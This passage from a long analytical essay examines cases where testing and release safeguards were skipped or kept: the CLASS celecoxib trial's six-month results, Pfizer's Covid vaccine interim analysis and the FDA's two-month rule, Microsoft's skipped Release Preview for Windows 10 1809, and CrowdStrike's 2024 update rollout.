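| Ulcer complications, first six months | 11 | 9 | 11 | 0.09 |
| Ulcer complications, after six months | 6 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Ulcer complications, whole trial | 17 | 10 | 11 | 0.45 |
| Complications and symptomatic ulcers, first six months | 30 | 20 | 29 | 0.02 |
| Complications and symptomatic ulcers, whole trial | 43 | 26 | 36 | 0.04 |

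In the first six months, patients on celecoxib had ulcer complications at about half the rate of patients on the other drugs, though even this difference was not statistically significant. Over the whole trial, the rates were 0.73 per 100 patient-years on celecoxib and 0.95 on the other drugs, a gap that chance could easily produce. Under a stricter definition of bleeding, also fixed in advance, there were 17 complications among patients on celecoxib and 5 among patients on diclofenac, a group half the size.

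Seven late complications are too few to show that celecoxib becomes more dangerous with time. Patients on celecoxib accounted for slightly over half of the treatment time after month six. If all the drugs had been equally risky, there would have been about a one in thirteen chance of six or more of the seven occurring on celecoxib. But the late results remove most of celecoxib's apparent advantage on the outcome the trial was designed to measure.

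Jüni and colleagues wrote that the full results "clearly contradict the published conclusions". That is a little too strong, because the paper's conclusion concerned complications and symptomatic ulcers combined, and the difference on that outcome was still significant at the end. But it came entirely from the comparison with ibuprofen. Celecoxib was not significantly better than diclofenac on either outcome at any point. The count of symptomatic ulcers also depends on who gets examined. The Therapeutics Initiative, a drug-information group in Vancouver, noted in its *COX-2 inhibitors update* (2002) that 3.4% of celecoxib patients had an endoscopy (an examination of the stomach with a camera), compared with 4.9% of the others. Celecoxib patients may have been examined less often because they had fewer symptoms, but that would also have left more of their ulcers undetected.

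### The dropout defence

Searle gave two reasons for the six-month analysis. First, six months was a clinically meaningful period and matched the length of the only earlier large trial of ulcer complications. Second, and more importantly, according to G.D. Searle & Co.'s *CLASS Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2001), so many high-risk patients had left the trial that the later figures were misleading.

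The second argument is serious. Suppose each group starts with 100 patients who have fragile stomachs. By month six, 60 have quit the older drug because of indigestion, while only 30 have quit the new one. The new drug's group then enters the second half of the trial with 70 fragile patients and the older drug's group with 40, so the new drug's group may have more bleeds from then on even if the new drug is gentler. Something like this could have happened with diclofenac. Stomach and bowel symptoms led 9.6% of patients on diclofenac to withdraw, compared with 7.5% on celecoxib.

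But the figure for ibuprofen was also 7.5%, and ibuprofen had no complications after six months. Jüni and colleagues added that patients had left gradually throughout the trial, with no jump after month six. Searle's explanation remains possible, since a steady loss of fragile patients still adds up, but month six was not an obvious place to stop counting. Of the 4,559 patients who withdrew, 3,395 had left by then, so the published results were subject to those losses too.

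The critics also doubted that symptoms identified the patients at risk. Searle counted only moderate or severe symptoms and found them in 5 of the 17 celecoxib patients with complications. Witter read the case summaries, included mild symptoms, and found symptoms in 12. If Witter's count is right, dropouts would have removed patients at risk from the celecoxib group as well. Witter still divided by the number of patients with moderate or severe symptoms, so the calculation is rough, but it shows how much the defence depended on excluding mild symptoms.

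Searle had also estimated how many complications the dropouts would have had if they had stayed. With these added, celecoxib came out significantly ahead of diclofenac over the whole trial (p = 0.044), but not of ibuprofen (p = 0.084). The authors could have published the full results with this adjustment and let readers judge it. Instead, according to Jüni and colleagues, the authors submitted the paper without telling JAMA that they already had the full results.

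### Why this differs from stopping early

A stopping rule keeps the false-positive rate known because investigators fix the rule in advance. The CLASS paper reports on a period that its investigators chose after the data were in, and nobody knows which other periods they would have accepted.

CLASS had clinic visits at about 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and an analysis could have ended at any of them. Freedom to report whichever period looks best raises the false-positive rate, just as repeated looks at the data do, and freedom to choose among outcomes and patient groups raises it further. Among patients not taking aspirin, there were 5 ulcer complications on celecoxib and 14 on the other drugs in the first six months (p = 0.04). Over the whole trial, the counts were 8 and 14 (p = 0.19). Silverstein and colleagues described this analysis as prespecified, while Witter wrote that it was not a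 prospectively defined endpoint. There is no evidence that anyone at Searle tried every combination, but readers could not tell from the paper whether anyone had.

The ethical argument for stopping early doesn't apply either. The PROWESS board could spare future patients a placebo by ending the trial, but omitting the later CLASS results protected no one because the volunteers had already taken the drugs for those months.

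The FDA had the full data, so mainly doctors were misled. Therapeutics Initiative had summarised the JAMA paper for doctors in February 2001, but changed its view after the FDA put its reviews online soon afterwards. By 2002 the journal's publisher had sold about 30,000 reprints of the paper, and 169 articles had cited it. Most of the 58 doctors whom Jüni and colleagues asked at a workshop in Berne in December 2001 had not realised there was a problem.

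Celecoxib may well be easier on the stomach than some of its rivals. *Cardiovascular risk of non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (FitzGerald, 2017) describes a later large trial, PRECISION, in which celecoxib caused fewer gastrointestinal events than ibuprofen or naproxen. That trial did not include diclofenac, which celecoxib had not outperformed in CLASS.

### How often plans change

The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group in Boston, collected data on about 950 trial protocols in 2022 and found that 76% had at least one substantial amendment, up from 57% in 2015. The average number per protocol had risen from 2.1 to 3.3. CenterWatch's *Protocol Amendments Continue to Increase, Report Shows* defines a substantial amendment as one that needs internal and outside approval and renewed consent from participants. For phase III trials, the large ones that usually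 come before approval, Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023) puts the share at 80% and the average at 3.5.

Earlier rounds of the Tufts research looked at the causes. Applied Clinical Trials reported that regulators requested only 16% of changes, and that the most common changes concerned who could enrol. Companies also cited new safety information, changes of strategy, design flaws and trouble finding volunteers. In a study that CenterWatch covered, 43% of amendments came before the first patient enrolled, when there were no results to react to.

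Adding a hospital or correcting a dose table does no harm to the evidence. Loosening the entry criteria because recruitment is slow is also harmless, provided that nobody involved has seen how the groups are doing. The PROWESS amendment came before the first interim analysis, and Searle added its extra three months while the treatment groups were still secret. People often make safety amendments because of what they have seen, but these are still usually justified, since they protect patients and rarely make the drug look better. Changes to the main outcome, the length of follow-up or the analysis are dangerous when made by someone who knows which choice favours the product.

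The Tufts figures don't separate these cases. An Emory University thesis, *Protocol Amendments and Probability of Success in Clinical Trials*, came a little closer by using an algorithm to analyze 13,584 trials of 313 drugs. About 18% of the trials had changed after registration, and changes, especially to the main outcome, were statistically linked to the drug's chance of success. This link can't show what the sponsors knew when they made the changes.

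### Outcomes switched between protocol and paper

The COMPare project at the University of Oxford, led by Ben Goldacre, checked for undeclared changes to the outcomes that trials measured. For six weeks in late 2015, the team compared the outcomes reported in every trial published in five leading medical journals with those in the trial's protocol or, if no protocol was available, the public registry. A changed outcome counted as correctly reported if the authors disclosed the change.

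Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 5.4 undeclared new outcomes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine published none.

Some editors objected to the method because registry entries are often incomplete and the full protocol is a better guide. Their objection had merit, since only 29 of the trials had a public protocol that predated the trial. COMPare also couldn't tell whether authors had switched an outcome because of the results or through carelessness. But all five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that requires authors to declare and explain such changes, so readers should have been able to tell which it was.

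### What the rules require

In the United States, a company must send the FDA an amendment for any change to a phase II or III trial that significantly affects patients' safety, the trial's scope or its scientific quality. An ethics board must also approve the change before it takes effect, but if the change removes an immediate hazard, investigators can make it at once and report it afterwards. European law similarly requires authorisation for changes likely to have a substantial impact on patients' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the data.

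These rules depend on how much a change matters, and separate guidance covers knowledge of the results. Under ICH's statistical guideline, E9, which dates from 1998, the year CLASS began, companies should finalise the analysis plan before they learn which patients received which treatment, and record both dates. They can still run other analyses afterwards, but the record shows that those analyses came later.

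Adaptive trials are designed to change in response to interim results, for instance by dropping a dose that isn't working. Under its 2019 guidance, the FDA accepts this if the company specifies the possible changes in advance, controls the false-positive rate and restricts access to the interim results. ICH released a draft international guideline on such trials, E20, for public comment in June 2025. The draft defines an adaptive design as one with "prospectively planned" modifications, so a change conceived after seeing the interim data does not qualify.

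## The Covid-19 vaccines of 2020: a waiting period that held

In the autumn of 2020, the makers of Covid-19 vaccines were under far more pressure to finish early than Lilly or Searle had been. The disease had killed more than a million people, and President Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the US election on 3 November. The FDA still asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose and authorised no Covid vaccine without that data.

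### The plan and the look that Pfizer dropped

Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech began their main trial on 27 July. Half of the volunteers received two doses of vaccine three weeks apart, and the other half received a placebo. The main outcome was confirmed Covid from seven days after the second dose, and the timing of each analysis depended on the number of cases, not on the calendar. Pfizer published the protocol, *A Phase 1/2/3 Study to Evaluate the Safety, Tolerability, Immunogenicity, and Efficacy*, in September. It set these boundaries for declaring that the vaccine worked:

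| Cases in both groups | Most cases allowed among the vaccinated | Efficacy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 76.9% |
| 62 | 15 | 68.1% |
| 92 | 25 | 62.7% |
| 120 | 35 | 58.8% |
| 164 (final) | 53 | 52.3% |

Efficacy is the share of cases that the vaccine prevents. With 6 cases in the vaccine group and 26 in the placebo group, efficacy is 1 − 6/26, or 76.9%.

The first look drew criticism. *Pfizer and BioNTech take the lead* (Langreth, Kresge and Griffin, 2020) reported that medical experts disagreed about analysing the data so early and that other companies planned to wait longer. A result of 6 cases in the vaccine group against 26 in the placebo group would have been consistent with a true efficacy of anywhere from about 43% to 92%. It would also have come when many volunteers were only weeks past their second dose.

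In late October the companies decided they wanted to drop the 32-case look and began discussing this with the FDA. Meanwhile, they told their laboratory to stop confirming cases and store the samples. The FDA knew about this, according to a report by the medical news site STAT that NATAP reproduced. The talks ended with a new minimum of 62 cases, and the laboratory resumed testing on Wednesday 4 November. By the time it caught up, there were 94 cases.

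On Sunday 8 November the data monitoring committee, made up of a statistician and four infectious-disease experts, saw the results for the first time and told the companies that the vaccine had easily succeeded. Pfizer (2020) announced the next day that efficacy was above 90%. With groups of equal size, that meant at most 8 of the 94 cases were among the vaccinated. A Pfizer spokesperson told Castaneda, a trade journalist, that the nearest boundary in the protocol was 62.7%. The final analysis followed on 18 November, with 170 cases. The Verge's *Updated analysis shows Pfizer vaccine is 95 percent effective* (2020) reports that 162 were in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

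The companies changed the plan mid-trial, but they made it stricter, and they did so while almost nobody at Pfizer could see which group the cases came from. In hindsight, the early look would almost certainly have given the right answer. With 95% efficacy, an average of one or two of the first 32 cases would have been in the vaccine group, and the boundary allowed six.

### Why two months

On 6 October, the FDA published its guidance on emergency use authorisation, a faster and more provisional route than full approval. The FDA asked for a median of at least two months' follow-up after the final dose, so at least half of the vaccinated volunteers had to be followed for that long. It also wanted safety data on more than 3,000 vaccinated people, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Industry backs clear FDA standards for COVID vaccine authorization* (2020). KUNC's *FDA releases long-awaited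 COVID-19 vaccine guidance* (2020) reports a further requirement of at least five severe cases of Covid in the placebo group. With fewer, there would be little evidence on whether a vaccine prevented severe disease. A Pfizer vice president said that none of the 94 cases in the first analysis had been severe, which meant that the trial did not yet meet this requirement.

In *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*, two senior FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), gave two reasons for the two-month wait. First, harms plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to observe and evaluate them. Second, some of the antibodies that appear soon after vaccination peak within two to four weeks, so a vaccine could look excellent in the first month and then become less effective. A substantial decline might start to show in the second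 month.

Krause and Gruber presented two months as a minimum. The FDA generally wants at least six months of safety follow-up for full approval, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months for its emergency listing. They conceded an argument for waiting longer, since some of the vaccines used technology that no licensed vaccine had used. They justified the shorter period by the emergency, long experience with other vaccines, and the high efficacy the FDA would require.

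In effect, the rule prevented authorisation before the election. The earliest volunteers had their second dose in mid-August and reached two months of follow-up in mid-October, but half of all volunteers had to reach that point, which Pfizer expected in the third week of November. Pfizer had also enlarged the trial from 30,000 people to 44,000 in September, as TribLive reported, and the later volunteers lowered the median follow-up. The median that eventually met the rule covered about 38,000 volunteers who had enrolled by 9 October.

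### The White House's resistance

BioCentury's *Bourla, FDA leaders say two-month follow-up key to timing* (2020) reports that the administration held up the guidance for weeks in a dispute centered on the two-month rule. FDA staff then put some of their advice in briefing papers for a public meeting of outside advisers. The guidance itself came out hours later, according to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020). Two administration officials told reporters that nobody had blocked it and it had simply gone through review. Trump complained on Twitter that the rules made it harder to speed up vaccines before the election.

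On 16 October Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, said in an open letter that the company could apply in late November at the earliest. Krause and Gruber warned in their article, published the same day, that cutting the two months "could destroy the scientific credibility" of any authorisation. When the advisers met six days later, some of the pressure was for a longer wait. RAPS reported that Sheldon Toubman, the consumer representative, asked whether two months was "a little short".

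Pfizer applied on 20 November. The advisers voted 17 to 4 in favour on 10 December, with one abstention, and the FDA authorised the vaccine the next day. The Washington Post reported that the White House chief of staff had told the FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, to authorise it that day or resign. Hahn said this account of their call was untrue. The two-month waiting period had already passed by then, and the dispute was over whether to authorise the vaccine a few hours sooner.

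### What did the holding

The companies' public promise probably had the least effect by itself. On 8 September the chief executives of nine vaccine makers, including Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna, pledged to apply only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", according to Dyer's *Covid-19* in the medical journal BMJ. The promise set no length of follow-up, and a good result at 32 cases would arguably have satisfied it. But it publicly tied the companies to the regulator's judgement, so attacking the regulator's standard a month later would have been awkward.

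They also had a commercial reason to want a strict one, because vaccine makers sell to healthy people, who can refuse. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would take a Covid vaccine fell from 72% in May to 51% in September.

Publishing the protocols let outsiders see and criticise the interim analysis at 32 cases. But Pfizer's published plan did not require a two-month wait before applying for authorisation, so publication alone could not have enforced one.

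The FDA's power to refuse an application made its guidance more than advice, but that power does not explain why the agency held firm in October. It had the same power earlier in 2020, when it authorised two Covid treatments that Trump had promoted. In March it authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on very thin evidence, and it had to revoke that authorisation in June. In August it authorised blood plasma from recovered patients, and Hahn apologised for overstating the benefit.

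The vaccine case differed because the FDA had published a specific waiting period before anyone knew the results. Its staff were also speaking out more publicly than usual. KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge* cites a New York Times report that senior regulators were discussing a joint statement of their own, and eight of them published one in USA Today that week. After the briefing papers came out, anyone who shortened the wait would have had to do so publicly, against both the agency's own scientists and the largest companies. The power to refuse was necessary, and publicity probably made it possible to use. The evidence for publicity's role is mostly the order of events, which the officials who denied any blockage would interpret differently.

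### What the wait cost

People were dying of Covid throughout the wait. Some economists, including Alex Tabarrok, argued that regulators count the victims of a bad vaccine and overlook the people who die while a good one is under review.

Sumedha Gupta and colleagues calculated in Health Affairs in 2021 that vaccination had prevented about 140,000 deaths in the United States by 9 May 2021. That was some twenty weeks after vaccination began, so the average was about 7,000 deaths prevented a week. Delaying the whole programme by one week would have led to roughly that many more deaths. The true figure is probably lower, because factories were already producing doses, and the stocks built up during a delay could have helped a later start partly catch up.

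Worldwide numbers are much larger. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or about 277,000 a week. But the FDA's decision did not determine how quickly the rest of the world was vaccinated. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, and supply limited vaccination in most countries in 2021.

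Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied 11 days later. At 7,000 deaths a week, the rule could account for up to 11,000 deaths, though some of those days might have passed anyway because Pfizer was still preparing its manufacturing data. If the company had kept the 32-case look and used it to apply in late October, the difference would have been three or four weeks, or 20,000 to 30,000 lives at the same rate. The FDA's review took another three weeks, so the agency's own procedures may have delayed the vaccine as much as the waiting period did.

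The objection is hardest to answer for the very old. In December 2020 Covid was killing about 5,000 of the roughly 1.2 million residents of American nursing homes each week, or about 1 in 240. By 8 November about 19,500 people had received both doses of the vaccine, and the monitoring committee had reported no serious safety concerns. By the rule of three, a serious harm that none of them had suffered was unlikely to be more common than 1 in 6,500. Frail people might have reacted worse than the volunteers, but the residents' weekly risk of dying from Covid was far higher than 1 in 6,500, and the FDA could have limited an earlier authorisation to nursing homes.

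But distrust also causes deaths. If a shorter wait had led fewer people to get vaccinated, and so reduced the benefit of vaccination by 5%, about 7,000 more Americans would have died by May, as many as from a week's delay. Nobody knows whether a shorter wait would have had that effect. Willingness to be vaccinated rose to 60% in Pew's November survey, but by then the companies had announced remarkably good results, which may explain the rise better than the waiting period does.

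### The dispute over the pause

Trump accused Pfizer in November 2020 of holding back news about its vaccine until after the election. The accusation resurfaced in 2025 over remarks attributed to Philip Dormitzer, who had helped lead Pfizer's vaccine research before moving to its rival GSK in 2021. After the 2024 election, GSK told federal prosecutors in New York about the remarks, which it said Dormitzer had made to its staff. The House Judiciary Committee opened an inquiry in May 2025.

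According to GSK, Dormitzer asked for a transfer to Canada for fear of investigation and said that the timing of the vaccine "wasn't a coincidence". According to a letter from the House Judiciary Committee (2025), Dormitzer allegedly told a GSK lawyer that Pfizer's three most senior research executives had been involved in deliberately slowing the testing so that it would not finish before the election. This claim does not involve withholding finished results.

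Dormitzer denies this. In a statement quoted in Fierce Pharma's *House lawmakers probe claim Pfizer delayed COVID vaccine data* (2025), he said the team did "everything we could" to reach the FDA as early as possible. After the committee issued a subpoena, he wrote to it calling the charge a "false conspiracy theory", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Pfizer Doctor Tells Congress He Didn’t Delay Covid Shot Data* (2025). Pfizer has also denied any link to the election, and Bourla said in 2020 that he learned of the results only on 8 November. Even GSK said Dormitzer had not implicated Bourla. The inquiry has produced no public finding that settles the matter.

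Pfizer disclosed the pause in testing in 2020. The pause ended the day after the election, which looks suspicious, but it also had an ordinary purpose. Under the protocol, the 32nd confirmed case would have triggered the analysis that the companies were asking to drop. The new evidence comes only from GSK, which reported what a former employee said and was suing Pfizer over vaccine patents at the time. Without the pause, good news might well have come before 3 November, but the vaccine would not have arrived sooner, because Pfizer still had to wait for the two-month median.

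### What the follow-up could not show

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, turned out to be a rare side effect, mainly in young men and teenage boys. Matthew Oster and colleagues, using reports to US authorities, put the rate after the second Pfizer dose at about 106 per million among boys aged 16 and 17. In a trial with a thousand vaccinated boys of that age, the expected number of cases would be 0.1. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one case, Pfizer would have needed to vaccinate about 28,000 boys. A longer wait would not have helped, since most cases began within a week of the dose.

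Surveillance after authorisation found the myocarditis risk. Israel had vaccinated its population very quickly, and its health ministry began investigating cases in early 2021. US military doctors described 23 patients that June. American officials combined reports from doctors and patients with comparisons of health records, and the FDA added a warning on 25 June. By then Americans had received about 300 million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and Moderna's similar one. Politicians still dispute whether officials took safety signals seriously enough. The Republican senator Ron Johnson (2026) accused them at a Senate hearing of ignoring alarming data.

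The same surveillance detected an even rarer harm, an unusual kind of blood clot, from Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. US authorities paused use of the vaccine in April 2021 after six reported cases among about 6.8 million doses.

Two months was also too short to show how long protection lasts, as Krause and Gruber had acknowledged. In Pfizer's trial, efficacy fell from 96% in the first two months after the second dose to 84% after four months. Krause and Gruber had urged companies to keep their placebo groups for as long as feasible, and Pfizer had planned to follow volunteers for two years. But once an effective vaccine was available, withholding it from volunteers was hard to justify. Pfizer began offering it to the placebo group in December 2020, and within a few months most of that group had been vaccinated.

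## Windows 10 in October 2018: a skipped preview stage

The FDA specified a two-month wait, so anyone could see whether the agency was keeping to it. Microsoft's plan for testing new versions of Windows was much looser. It described a series of stages but set no minimum time for any of them, and in October 2018 the company skipped the last stage before releasing a new version.

### The rings

Members of the Windows Insider Program volunteer to run unfinished versions of Windows and report faults. In 2018 they could choose among three groups, called release rings. The Fast ring received each new build (a numbered working version of the software) first and encountered the most faults. The Slow ring received builds later, with the worst problems fixed. Microsoft had added the third ring, Release Preview, in February 2016. Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Mobile Insider Preview Build 10586.107*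 (2016) recommends it to people who want early updates "with minimal risk to their devices".

People in Release Preview stayed on the current public version of Windows and mostly tested patches for it. They also received each new version once Microsoft finished it, usually a week or so before everyone else, according to Tyrsina (2018), in *Release Preview finally updated to 17763.1*. *Windows Insider Program overview*, a copy of Microsoft's guide for testers, states that each build goes to progressively larger audiences and has to meet a set of criteria before it moves on. But it also states that there is "no set requirement" for how builds reach each ring.

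The final preview was therefore closer to a custom than a commitment, though Microsoft had followed it consistently. Woody (2018), in *Surprise! Microsoft is using the Insider Release Preview Ring correctly*, treated patches as what the ring was for, but a commenter on the article pointed out that versions 1607 to 1803 had all passed through it. The Register's *Windows 10 1809* (2018) adds that testers in the ring had found the show-stopping bugs in version 1803, the April 2018 Update.

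### The release and the withdrawal

Microsoft numbers Windows 10 versions by year and month, and it released version 1809 to the public as the October 2018 Update. Volunteers had been testing early builds for months. The table tracks the finished build, 17763, with dates from Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 10 Insider Preview Build 17763* (2018) and the company's later posts.

| Date in 2018 | What happened |
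|---|---|
| 18 September | Fast ring receives the build |
| 20 September | Slow ring receives it |
| 2 October | Release Preview and the public receive it on the same day |
| About 4 October | Microsoft withdraws it |
| 9 October | Slow and Release Preview rings receive a corrected build |
| 16 and 30 October | Both rings receive further fixes |
| 13 November | Microsoft releases the update to the public again |

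At first, only people who opened the Windows settings and clicked "check for updates" could get the new version. This was a staged rollout, in which a company releases software to a small group and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. The Register told anyone who clicked, "Welcome to the Release Preview ring". Some of these people found their documents or pictures missing.

Microsoft stopped the rollout after two days and withdrew every copy of version 1809, including the server edition. It had never done this with a Windows 10 update before, according to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018). The original build had spent twelve days in the Slow ring and none in Release Preview, while its corrected successors spent five weeks in the two rings.

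### How the files disappeared

Windows keeps personal files in standard folders such as Documents and Pictures, normally on the computer's main drive. A user who runs short of space can tell Windows to use a folder on another drive. Windows then offers to move the existing files. If the user declines, there are two Documents folders, a new one that Windows uses and an old one that still holds the earlier files.

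After the April update, some people who had redirected their folders complained about extra, empty copies. Microsoft added code to version 1809 to remove these copies. Microsoft explained on 9 October that this code interacted badly with another change to how the update was put together, so the update left the new folders intact but deleted the old ones, even when they had files in them.

The same thing could happen to people who had redirected a folder to OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage service. Some had only turned on an automatic saving option in an early version of OneDrive, which redirected the folder and left the old files behind, so they may not have known they had two folders.

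The fault therefore depended on a computer's history. A tester who installed the update on a new machine, or on one where the user had moved the files along with the folder, would have seen nothing wrong.

### Good averages

Four months earlier, Microsoft's *AI powers Windows 10 April 2018 Update rollout* (2018) had reported that more than 250 million machines were running the April update, which reached that total in less than half the time the previous version took. It also reported 20% fewer system stability problems, higher user satisfaction and fewer users contacting support. In November, Microsoft added that the April update had the highest Net Promoter Score of any Windows 10 version. The score compares satisfied users with dissatisfied ones.

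Microsoft probably reported these figures in good faith, but they were weak evidence about the October version, partly because the code that deleted users' folders did not exist in April. Microsoft had also used a machine-learning model to pick the computers most likely to update smoothly and had offered them the April version first. It had tried this only on a limited scale with the previous version, so some of the improvement may have come from the choice of machines. In addition, the average satisfaction score of 250 million users would hardly change if one in ten thousand lost a folder of photographs.

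### The testers' reports

According to Thurrott's *Microsoft Has A Software Quality Problem*, some Insider testers had reported deleted files up to three months before the release. Insiders send problems and suggestions to Microsoft through an app called Feedback Hub, where others can vote for them. Most of these reports had between three and ten votes, and Thurrott concluded that Microsoft had probably never noticed them.

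Ranking reports by votes works well for common annoyances but badly for rare disasters. Suppose 100,000 testers install a build and one in a hundred wants a more modern-looking file manager. That suggestion can get 1,000 votes. If the build also destroys the documents of one tester in ten thousand, the report of that bug can get at most ten votes from the people affected, and only if they all find the same report.

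Microsoft had a feature that grouped similar reports and added up their votes. In MacSurfer's *Windows 10 1809 bungle*, the Windows specialist Rafael Rivera says the feature had failed to group the many reports of data loss, "so they got buried in the noise".

Besides votes, Microsoft's teams had regular emails listing new and trending reports, according to a programme manager named Sawaya quoted in Softpedia's *Is Microsoft Ignoring Windows 10 Bug Reports*. Unnamed people familiar with the matter gave a different explanation in Windows Central's *How a major bug in the Windows 10 October 2018 Update slipped*, saying that engineers had seen the reports but misread them. For two years, a few users a month had complained of losing their files after an update, when Windows had only logged them into a temporary account and the files were safe in their usual one. Microsoft had responded by adding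 an explanatory message, and the engineers assumed that the new complaints had the same cause.

Choosing between these accounts is hard because the first is an outsider's inference from vote counts and the second rests on anonymous sources. Both could be true of different reports. But the remedy depends on which account applies, because moving a report up the list doesn't help if the engineer who reads it believes the files are still there.

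### How many testers would have been enough

Microsoft put reports of actual data loss at "one one-hundredth of one percent" of installations, or 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, about 30,000 testers would have to install the update for a 95% chance that at least one loses files.

| Testers who install the update | Expected number who lose files | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
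| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

These numbers assume that every victim notices the loss and reports it. If only one in ten does, getting a single report would take 300,000 testers. Microsoft's rate is also uncertain, because people who had not yet missed their files could not have reported them. The rate also comes from people who went looking for the update, and they may redirect their folders more often than most. But if it had held across the 700 million devices then running Windows 10, about 70,000 would have lost files.

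There were enough testers for the fault to show up in Feedback Hub reports, so another week or two of testing might not have changed anything. An analysis quoted in the forum thread *Good article on the root of Windows quality problems* argues that with a longer development period, Microsoft would just have ignored the bug for six months instead of three.

That is a fair objection to more testing of the same kind, but Release Preview would have been a different kind of test. Its members ran the public version of Windows, so they would have upgraded from the April update, as ordinary customers would. Most Fast-ring testers had made that move months before, and any old folders on their machines were probably gone by the time the finished build arrived. Microsoft also warned Fast-ring testers to be ready to reinstall Windows, so they had good reason not to keep family photographs on their test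 machines.

The first members of the public to install version 1809 were in much the same position as Release Preview testers, and their complaints led Microsoft to stop the rollout within two days. A preview of about a week might well have produced the same complaints if the group of testers was large enough, though someone at Microsoft would still have had to take the complaints seriously.

### What Microsoft has said about the skip

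On the day of the release, Brandon LeBlanc of the Windows Insider team answered questions about it on Twitter. He called it "a small change in our approach" and said that the Slow ring had helped identify any show-stopping bugs this time. In another reply, which Tyrsina reproduced, he wrote that the team had done it "on purpose" and was using Release Preview for "servicing validation and roll-out testing". Servicing means patching a version that is already out.

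So Microsoft skipped the preview deliberately and had a new use in mind for the ring. LeBlanc did not say why the company made the change with this version, who decided on it, or whether anyone had considered what the preview might have caught. The Register attributed Microsoft's confidence to how little was new in the update, but cited nobody at the company.

Microsoft described the technical fault in detail on 9 October. On 13 November it published a long account of how it tests Windows, along with *Resuming the rollout of the Windows 10 October 2018 Update* (2018). Microsoft did not mention in any of these posts that it had released the build to the public without a preview in the last ring. The good figures for the April update came before the decision to skip that preview, but no public statement connects the two.

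### What changed afterwards

On 9 October, the day it sent the corrected build to testers, Microsoft began letting people rate the severity of the problems they reported. The company said it expected this to help it monitor the most damaging faults even when few people reported them. Windows Central described the scale as running from one to ten and expected many testers to exaggerate.

Microsoft also slowed the second release, after pointing out that the April update had been its fastest ever. In *Improving the Windows 10 update experience with control, quality and transparency* (2019), it promised that the next version, the May 2019 Update, would spend more time in Release Preview. During the preview, Microsoft, computer makers and software companies would install the finished build on their own employees' machines. Microsoft was also training software to pick out rare but severe problems,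 especially data loss, from about 20,000 pieces of feedback a day, and aimed to find them within hours instead of days.

The build entered the ring on 8 April, when Microsoft published *Releasing the May 2019 Update to the Release Preview Ring* (2019), and stayed there for 43 days. When the public release began on 21 May, Microsoft's *How to get the Windows 10 May 2019 Update* (2019) cited "positive data" from the longer preview as the basis for going ahead. Of these measures, the search for rare and severe reports comes closest to addressing what went wrong in 2018, because a longer preview can expose more users to file loss but doesn't ensure that anyone believes their reports.

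### Release Preview in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft renamed the rings "channels" in 2020 and kept Release Preview as the last of them (Microsoft, *Introducing Windows Insider Channels*, 2020). In 2025 and early 2026, Microsoft still described it as the channel where volunteers and companies' IT staff get the next version of Windows before its general release. Monthly updates also go through it, including one in February 2026 (Microsoft, *Releasing Windows 11 Builds 26100.7918 and 26200.7918 to the Release Preview Channel*, 2026).

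Microsoft made the Release Preview stage less prominent in an April 2026 overhaul. *Improving your Windows Insider experience* (2026) describes two main channels, Experimental and Beta, with Release Preview moved to the advanced settings. Release Preview is now mainly for business customers and for volunteers who want finished builds "in the days leading up to broad release".

The 2026 version of Windows 11, 26H2, did go through Release Preview. Microsoft put it there on 27 August (*Releasing Windows 11, version 26H2 to the Release Preview Channel*, 2026) and released it to the public 33 days later, on 29 September (Bowden, *Microsoft releases Windows 11 version 26H2*, 2026). That preview was almost as long as the one in 2019, but there was less to test. Version 26H2 shares its features with the two versions before it, and Microsoft had already introduced many of them through monthly updates.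 Much of the new code in Windows now reaches customers that way, so the short previews before each monthly update are probably the ones that matter most.

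## CrowdStrike in July 2024: past successes in place of a new test

The security company CrowdStrike released some software updates in stages and sent others to all its customers at once. On 19 July 2024, an update of the second kind crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call centres stopped working. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage affected about a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, which lost a total of $5.4 billion. IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike’s outage impact IT teams?* (2025) notes that this figure excludes Microsoft.

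### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each customer's computers to watch for signs of an attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor activity across the machine and keep an intruder from switching it off. But an error in the kernel can crash the whole computer, not just one program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how the company tested its updates. New sensor code went through automated and manual tests, then was released to CrowdStrike's own computers, then to customers who had signed up as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

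The other kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, is data that specifies which patterns of behaviour the sensor should look for. CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 of these updates a day as it learned of new methods of attack. A program called the Content Validator checked each update, and the company then sent it to all customers in one session. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, explained this to Congress in September 2024 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, 2025).

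Meyers said CrowdStrike had not treated content as code because it was "strictly configuration information". But bad data can crash a program in the kernel just as bad code can. Customers who stayed a version behind on the sensor as a precaution still received new content immediately.

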